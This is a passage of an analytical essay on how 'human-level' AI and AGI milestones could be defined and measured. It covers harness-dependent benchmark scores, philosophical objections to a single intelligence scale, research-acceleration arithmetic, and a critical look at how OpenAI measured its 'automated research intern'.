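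The argument for attaching a rule to the weights is that they are a definite object with a known developer. A company can copy them exactly, and if it publishes them it can't take them back. The rule also wouldn't have to change with every software update. But S is undefined until someone chooses h and b. The law could still make the developer of certain weights responsible for testing them, as long as it also specified how to test them.

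What counts as part of the model also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that researchers outside OpenAI first added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

A standard harness makes results easy to repeat and fair to compare, because every model faces the same conditions and no company can raise its score by spending more on supporting software. It is the best choice for tracking progress or settling a forecast. However, a model may do badly because the harness doesn't suit how its developer trained it, as happened to Sol. Chollet's rule would partly fix this by allowing general settings. Whenever testers update the standard, they should run some older models on both the old and new versions, so that a change of harness isn't mistaken for a jump in ability.

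The highest achievable score matters most for safety, since someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever harness works best. If the standard harness h₀ and budget b₀ are among the options, then

max S(w, h, b) ≥ S(w, h₀, b₀),

and the difference can be large. It was at least 37 points for Astra. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, which would be a bigger gain still. If Nvidia used the public games, though, the result would be hard to interpret, since replaying human moves clears those too.

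Nobody can try every harness, so the best score testers have found is only a lower bound on the highest possible score. A rule would have to set a budget and exclude harnesses whose builders had seen the test tasks, or a stored list of answers would count as ability. It might also set its threshold below the level that causes concern, to leave a margin for better harnesses later. Choosing that margin is difficult because the same two settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's best score on the private ones.

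Retesting would help even when the weights haven't changed. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described an experimental feature of its coding software that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after its context fills up. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks, so a safety test from launch day might not cover the system that most programmers were using a month later.

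## Whether a human-level milestone is worth keeping

Even if testers agreed on a harness, a budget and a margin for error, they would still need a reason to set the threshold at human level. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a good reason exists, and some would drop the phrase "human level".

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progresses along a single scale from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to count or weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will give it a very different number.

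AI has been called "strange" because it combines abilities beyond any human's with mistakes that few humans would make. If intelligence were a single quantity, an image classifier that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would rank far below us. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. On this view, one bizarre failure or one brilliant result isn't enough to judge a system's general intelligence.

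Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call the human standard arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack human skills such as spelling, so machines could be measured against apes instead. The standard is human-centred but not arbitrary, because humans currently do the work that machines might take over and write the laws and contracts that depend on the comparison.

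Their case is weak where they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly with one another, because the general factor in people's test scores suggests otherwise. But their argument about machines doesn't depend on his view, since nobody has shown that skills correlate in machines as they do in people.

The best reply to them is that a purpose narrows the list of dimensions. An insurer that wants to automate its claims department doesn't care whether the machine can cook. Suppose the job has two parts, reading claims and spotting fraud. The machine scores 90 and 60 on them, and the staff score 70 on both. If reading claims has weight w, the machine's total is

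90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w,

which is above 70 whenever w is more than a third. The managers may never agree on the exact weight, but if all of them put it between 0.5 and 0.8, they will agree that the machine is ahead. So a ranking can hold under every weighting that anyone seriously proposes, even if no single weighting is correct.

Averaging the scores works only if strengths can make up for weaknesses. If one missed fraud costs more than a year of careful reading saves, the insurer shouldn't average them. The result also supports a claim about insurance work, which is much narrower than a claim about human-level intelligence.

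The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to behave just like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard, which is a reason to worry about the broader phrase. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, similarly argues that an AI wouldn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous. One reader took "human-level" to mean the level of the median person. The post's author replied that passing the median would be no more meaningful than passing an IQ of 95, 107 or 126. That seems right, and it is a reason not to use the median as an alarm, though the median could still serve as a description.

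### A property that depends on the mixture of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" that can't define AGI. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks for them. Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a way of scoring, and a budget. This definition covers most of what a claim of human-level performance has to specify, but it compares the system with a pass mark instead of with humans.

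The definition has nine requirements. The simplest is breadth, which requires that on a randomly drawn task

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures that the definition tolerates. Majumdar then proves a series of theorems, some of which are sounder than others:

| Result | Premise | What follows for real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent is AGI depends on the mixture of tasks | It does better on some tasks than on others | True of every real system, and of people |
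| A change in the mixture can make the agent fail | It fails at least one possible task | True, if the change is big enough |
| The average score that an agent can guarantee under any mixture is its score on its worst task | The list of tasks is finite | True, and equivalent to the "every task" rule |
| An agent isn't robust if rewording hurts it on any share of tasks | Rewording hurts it somewhere | True only if the definition allows no exceptions |
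| No program can correctly certify AGI for every agent | Rice's theorem applies to these agents | Doubtful, because the agents have fixed budgets |

Majumdar's abstract describes the second result as showing that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mixture can invalidate AGI, but the proof shows less. It moves probability onto a task that the agent fails, and the amount moved has to be larger than δ. If the definition allows 10 percent failures, more than 10 percent of the mixture has to change for the proof to work.

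The size of change that matters depends on the agent's margin. Changing s percent of the mixture can raise the failure rate by at most s percentage points. An agent that fails on a share f of tasks therefore stays within the limit as long as the change is no larger than

δ − f.

If the limit is a 10 percent failure rate, an agent that fails on 4 percent of tasks still passes after any change that adds up to six points, while an agent that fails on exactly 10 percent can lose its status through the slightest change. Anyone who announces that a system has passed should therefore publish its margin.

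The theorem on robustness contains a mistake. If the definition allows rewording to harm performance on 5 percent of tasks, and rewording actually harms it on 1 percent, the agent meets the requirement. But the theorem implies that the agent fails, because the proof omits the 5 percent allowance. Experiments, such as those on prompt formats, can test whether real systems are fragile in this way.

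Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. Majumdar's agents have to stop within a budget, so a tester could run an agent on every task in a finite list and count its failures. This might take impractically long, but it is possible in principle.

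Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that is right about every possible agent. A tester can still gather strong evidence about a particular agent. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 tasks from an agreed mixture and the agent fails 20. If its true failure rate were 5 percent or more, the chance of so few failures would be less than one in 100,000. A developer could gather the same evidence, as could an AI system checking its successor. This weakens Majumdar's conclusion that plans for self-improving AI are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI to certify its own generality.

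Majumdar also calls it a category error to forecast when AGI will arrive. That criticism is fair for forecasts that don't specify the tasks or the budget, but once a forecast specifies both, a system can meet the definition on a particular day.

### Heaps and blurred boundaries

A simpler complaint is that "human-level" is vague. Ancient Greek philosophers studied vagueness with a puzzle about sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't make it a heap. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd. The step must fail at some number of grains, but nobody can say which number.

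Philosophers still disagree about the solution. Some think there is an exact number that we can't know. Others think that being a heap is a matter of degree. Still others call a pile definitely a heap if it counts as one on every reasonable way of drawing the line, and leave the cases in between undecided.

That last approach suits human-level AI well, because a pocket calculator is clearly below human level and a machine that beats everyone at everything is clearly not, even if we don't know where the boundary lies. The word "adult" works the same way. Nobody matures overnight at 18, but the law needs a line, and there is still a difference between adults and children.

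The heap puzzle can also mislead people about design changes. Its second step is plausible for ability. If one system isn't human-level, a slightly better one probably isn't either. But the step is false for changes to a system's parts or settings, because a small change can move the system across the whole blurred region. Removing a single weight from Llama-7B halved its average score, and changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

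Besides being blurry, the term "human-level" is hard to apply because AI has separated abilities that usually come together in people, such as passing a law exam and remembering last week's client. Something similar happened with death, which was once fairly easy to define because breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped at nearly the same time. After ventilators separated them, doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of them mattered, a question that better measurement of the heartbeat could not have settled.

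### The argument that human-level AI is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks accept that the boundary is blurred but argue that AI has crossed it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but that we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans, for example, clearly have general intelligence, and calculators clearly don't.

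They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Then they remove demands that individual people don't meet, such as perfect accuracy or mastery of every field. Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, sets out the three levels of evidence they use:

- ordinary conversation and basic literacy;
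- expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and his co-authors believe that leading language models have reached the first two levels. At the level of conversation, researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Chen's team adds that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads.

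The philosopher Edward Feser replied within days, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), that the definition is circular. If "cognitive" tasks are the ones that require intelligence, it means only that an intelligent system can do what requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on tasks doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite.

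The circularity is easy to repair. A definition can list the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ten domains, without using the word "cognitive". Whether a system can do them is then a factual question. But whoever writes the list has to defend it and can't quietly remove items that machines fail. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, thought the *Nature* article had removed items in something like this way. It began with nearly all the cognitive tasks humans can do, but when critics raised tasks that involve a body, it called the demand an anthropocentric bias.

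Feser's complaint about imitation is harder to answer. He thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language normally comes from this, but a computer can produce the same results without it, just as a conjuror can appear to do magic by sleight of hand. If he is right, no test score could prove that a machine is intelligent.

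If human-level AI means matching human performance, it doesn't matter whether a machine is intelligent or only simulates intelligence. A program that prints a correct proof has produced one, unlike a conjuror who only seems to saw a woman in half. One commenter on Feser's post pointed out that machines able to do any human job would have massive consequences either way.

The objection has more force against the *Nature* paper, which does claim that the machines are intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, described a giant look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed conversation test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers is part of the evidence. With other people we can usually skip that check, because we know they have human brains. The example shows that behaviour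 alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, though it doesn't prove that language models lack intelligence, since they aren't look-up tables.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people use "AGI" for something with economic effects. Olympiad medals and good conversation may be evidence of general intelligence, but they don't show that a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is about most economically valuable work.

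### Whether anything happens on the day

Another objection is that reaching even a precisely defined human-level milestone might change little at first. When the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, nobody needed a definition to see that it worked, and within weeks atomic bombs had helped to end a war. The arrival of AGI may be neither as obvious nor as immediately consequential. Nobody can see a system cross a line on a test, and its effects on the economy depend on how fast people put it to use. Firms have to build products around it, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to decide what they will permit. With electricity and computers, this took decades. If AGI follows the same pattern, a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and regulators nothing to act on.

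Investors' indifference to Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI is consistent with this so far.

The argument from slow adoption is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research. A laboratory that uses its own systems to do research doesn't have to wait for customers to reorganise. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, argues that AI able to automate scientific and technological work could cause an explosion in scientific progress and lead to a radically unfamiliar future. People who expect slow effects can answer that research has its own delays, since clinical trials take years and chip factories take time to build.

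Much of this disagreement is about how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose AI does a share a of research work s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before. The pace of research is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Pace if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
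| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When AI is very fast, most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. Automating the first 90 percent of the work raises the limit from 1 to 10 times the old pace, and automating the next 9 percent raises it from 10 to 100 times. So even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, research could speed up sharply once AI can do nearly everything a researcher does. This is probably the best argument for tracking an "every task" threshold, but the formula only supports including research tasks, not others such as writing novels. The sceptics could also be right, because if a tenth of the work is waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, the pace will never rise more than tenfold.

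OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree that matching people at everything is unimportant. According to a summary of his interview with the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, he doesn't expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028 but thinks they could transform the world without that.

A milestone with no natural importance can also matter a great deal once someone has written it into a rule. Microsoft's exclusive rights, for example, once depended on an announcement of AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition controls when someone can announce AGI, which can move company valuations and hasten or delay regulation.

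### Milestones defined by effects

People who care about AI's effects could define the milestone by those effects. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes that a good milestone should be clear and easy to judge, indicate real impact, measure the thing of interest directly, and leave no room for flukes. One fluke it describes is a 1984 book written by a program called Racter. The book met the description "first book by a computer", but it was mostly amusing nonsense and showed very little about machines' ability to write.

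Milestones based on real work have a less obvious flaw, which Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. Using an AI changes the work it is measured on. Many software projects publish a list of requested changes, and the share that an AI can complete is one measure of its usefulness. Suppose a list has 1,000 requests and a new AI can handle 600. Once programmers use it to clear those 600, the same AI scores zero on the 400 that remain. Jobs can change in the same way, as people move to work that machines can't yet do. One remedy is to count the completed requests that AI handled, but this measures AI in general use and can't assess a single new system.

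Second Thoughts found only two milestones on its list that met every condition: doing very well in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice, since a mathematics exam is a proxy for mathematical research much as the bar exam is a proxy for legal practice.

Three milestones tied to research avoid some of these problems:

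| Milestone | Can anyone observe it? | Who could measure it? | What could move it without better research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that automates science and technology | Probably only afterwards | Economists and historians of science | A different reading of "all" |
| An AI that does all of a laboratory's programming | Yes, from the laboratory's records | Mainly the laboratory | Counting lines of code instead of finished tasks |
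| AI that doubles the pace of a laboratory's research for a sustained period | Only by comparison with an estimate | The laboratory, or auditors with access | A different estimate of progress without AI |

Karnofsky defines the first of these as AI that can take over essentially all the human work required to make science and technology advance faster. This excludes work such as cutting hair and writing novels, so it avoids many disputes about which tasks to include. But the definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be, and "essentially all" needs a combining rule. If AI does everything except choose which questions to study, some readers will say it qualifies and others will say humans still do the most important job. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) also warns that trends in ability may be a poor guide to when such AI will arrive, partly because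 judgments about what counts as impressive are subjective.

An automated programmer is easier to observe, but its share of the work depends on what is counted. Suppose people at a company write 200 lines of code a day and AI writes 800, or 80 percent of the total. If a new version of the AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, its share rises to 89 percent although it does no more work. Counting finished tasks avoids this problem, but splitting one task into five would distort that count too.

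The effect of such a programmer also depends on how much research time goes to programming. If the share is 40 percent, doing it instantly speeds up research by a factor of 1.67, so a laboratory could automate all its programming without doubling its pace. If the same AI then learned to monitor experiments, and that took another 10 percent of the time, research would move at exactly twice its original pace. Adding a modest new tool could be enough to do this, so the twofold threshold can be as sensitive to a small design change as a test score is, though here the change would produce a real increase in research.

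The harder problem is working out how much of a twofold acceleration AI caused. Suppose a laboratory makes ten important improvements one year and 20 the next. If it also bought many more chips, it might have made 16 in the second year without AI. The acceleration due to AI is the actual number divided by the number expected without it, here 20/16, or 1.25. Someone who thinks the extra chips made no difference would put it at 2. People with the same records can therefore disagree about whether the laboratory has reached the threshold. Requiring the acceleration to last a year would filter out lucky months, but it wouldn't settle how much progress the laboratory would have made without AI.

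### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern shows how these problems combine. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

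The company defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. This is much clearer than a claim to have built AGI, because it specifies the kind of work and the length of the tasks, and doesn't imply that the system can work unsupervised.

The research-intern milestone doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, and a constant failure rate. It would then finish a three-day task of 24 working hours one time in eight. This agent would count as a research intern if "can carry out" means that it sometimes succeeds, but would fall far short if the phrase means that it succeeds four times out of five.

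Whether a system qualifies also depends on how much human help the definition allows. The summary of Heaven's interview describes the planned intern as a system that could tackle tasks of a few days independently, while the September definition says "under human direction". The two may differ only in emphasis, since a person can set a task and then leave the agent alone. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention. If "independently" means without such help, the system often fell short on tasks of a single day, though it can still qualify under the September wording.

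Intervention rates can change for reasons that have little to do with skill. If OpenAI required a person to approve every use of a powerful tool, its agents would need more interventions even if they were just as good at research. A feature that let agents keep better notes might reduce interventions without changing the model's weights.

The most widely reported figure was that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for each day a human researcher works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output. That is too generous because, as The Rundown AI points out, the figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats it as a sign of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

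Running time can even fall when agents improve. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, although the research would be just as good and finish sooner. The figure would rise if the agents became slower or spent hours on hopeless ideas. It also depends on who counts as a researcher, and OpenAI's count includes people in support roles.

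OpenAI's charts of success have a similar weakness, because they leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In an invented example, agents attempt 100 tasks, clearly succeed at 50, clearly fail at 20 and have uncertain outcomes on 30. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 71 percent, counting them as failures gives 50 percent, and counting them as successes gives 80 percent. If half of the clear successes needed human help, the agents clearly succeeded alone on 25 percent. The same agents could therefore pass or fail a threshold anywhere from 25 to 80 percent, depending on the rule for counting.

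Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing such cases by asking who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. For the research intern, the answer to most of these questions is OpenAI. The claim could still be true, and OpenAI did publish the unflattering figure on human intervention, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures how the system would do on tasks that OpenAI hadn't chosen.

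They could find out with a fairly simple test. Independent researchers could collect several dozen finished research projects that the system hadn't seen, record how long each took a skilled person, and set the budget, the permitted human help and the required success rate in advance. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety rules on AI companies, and a rule that depended on automated research would need such a test. OpenAI's target for the automated researcher is March 2028, so outsiders have time to agree on a test before the company announces a result.
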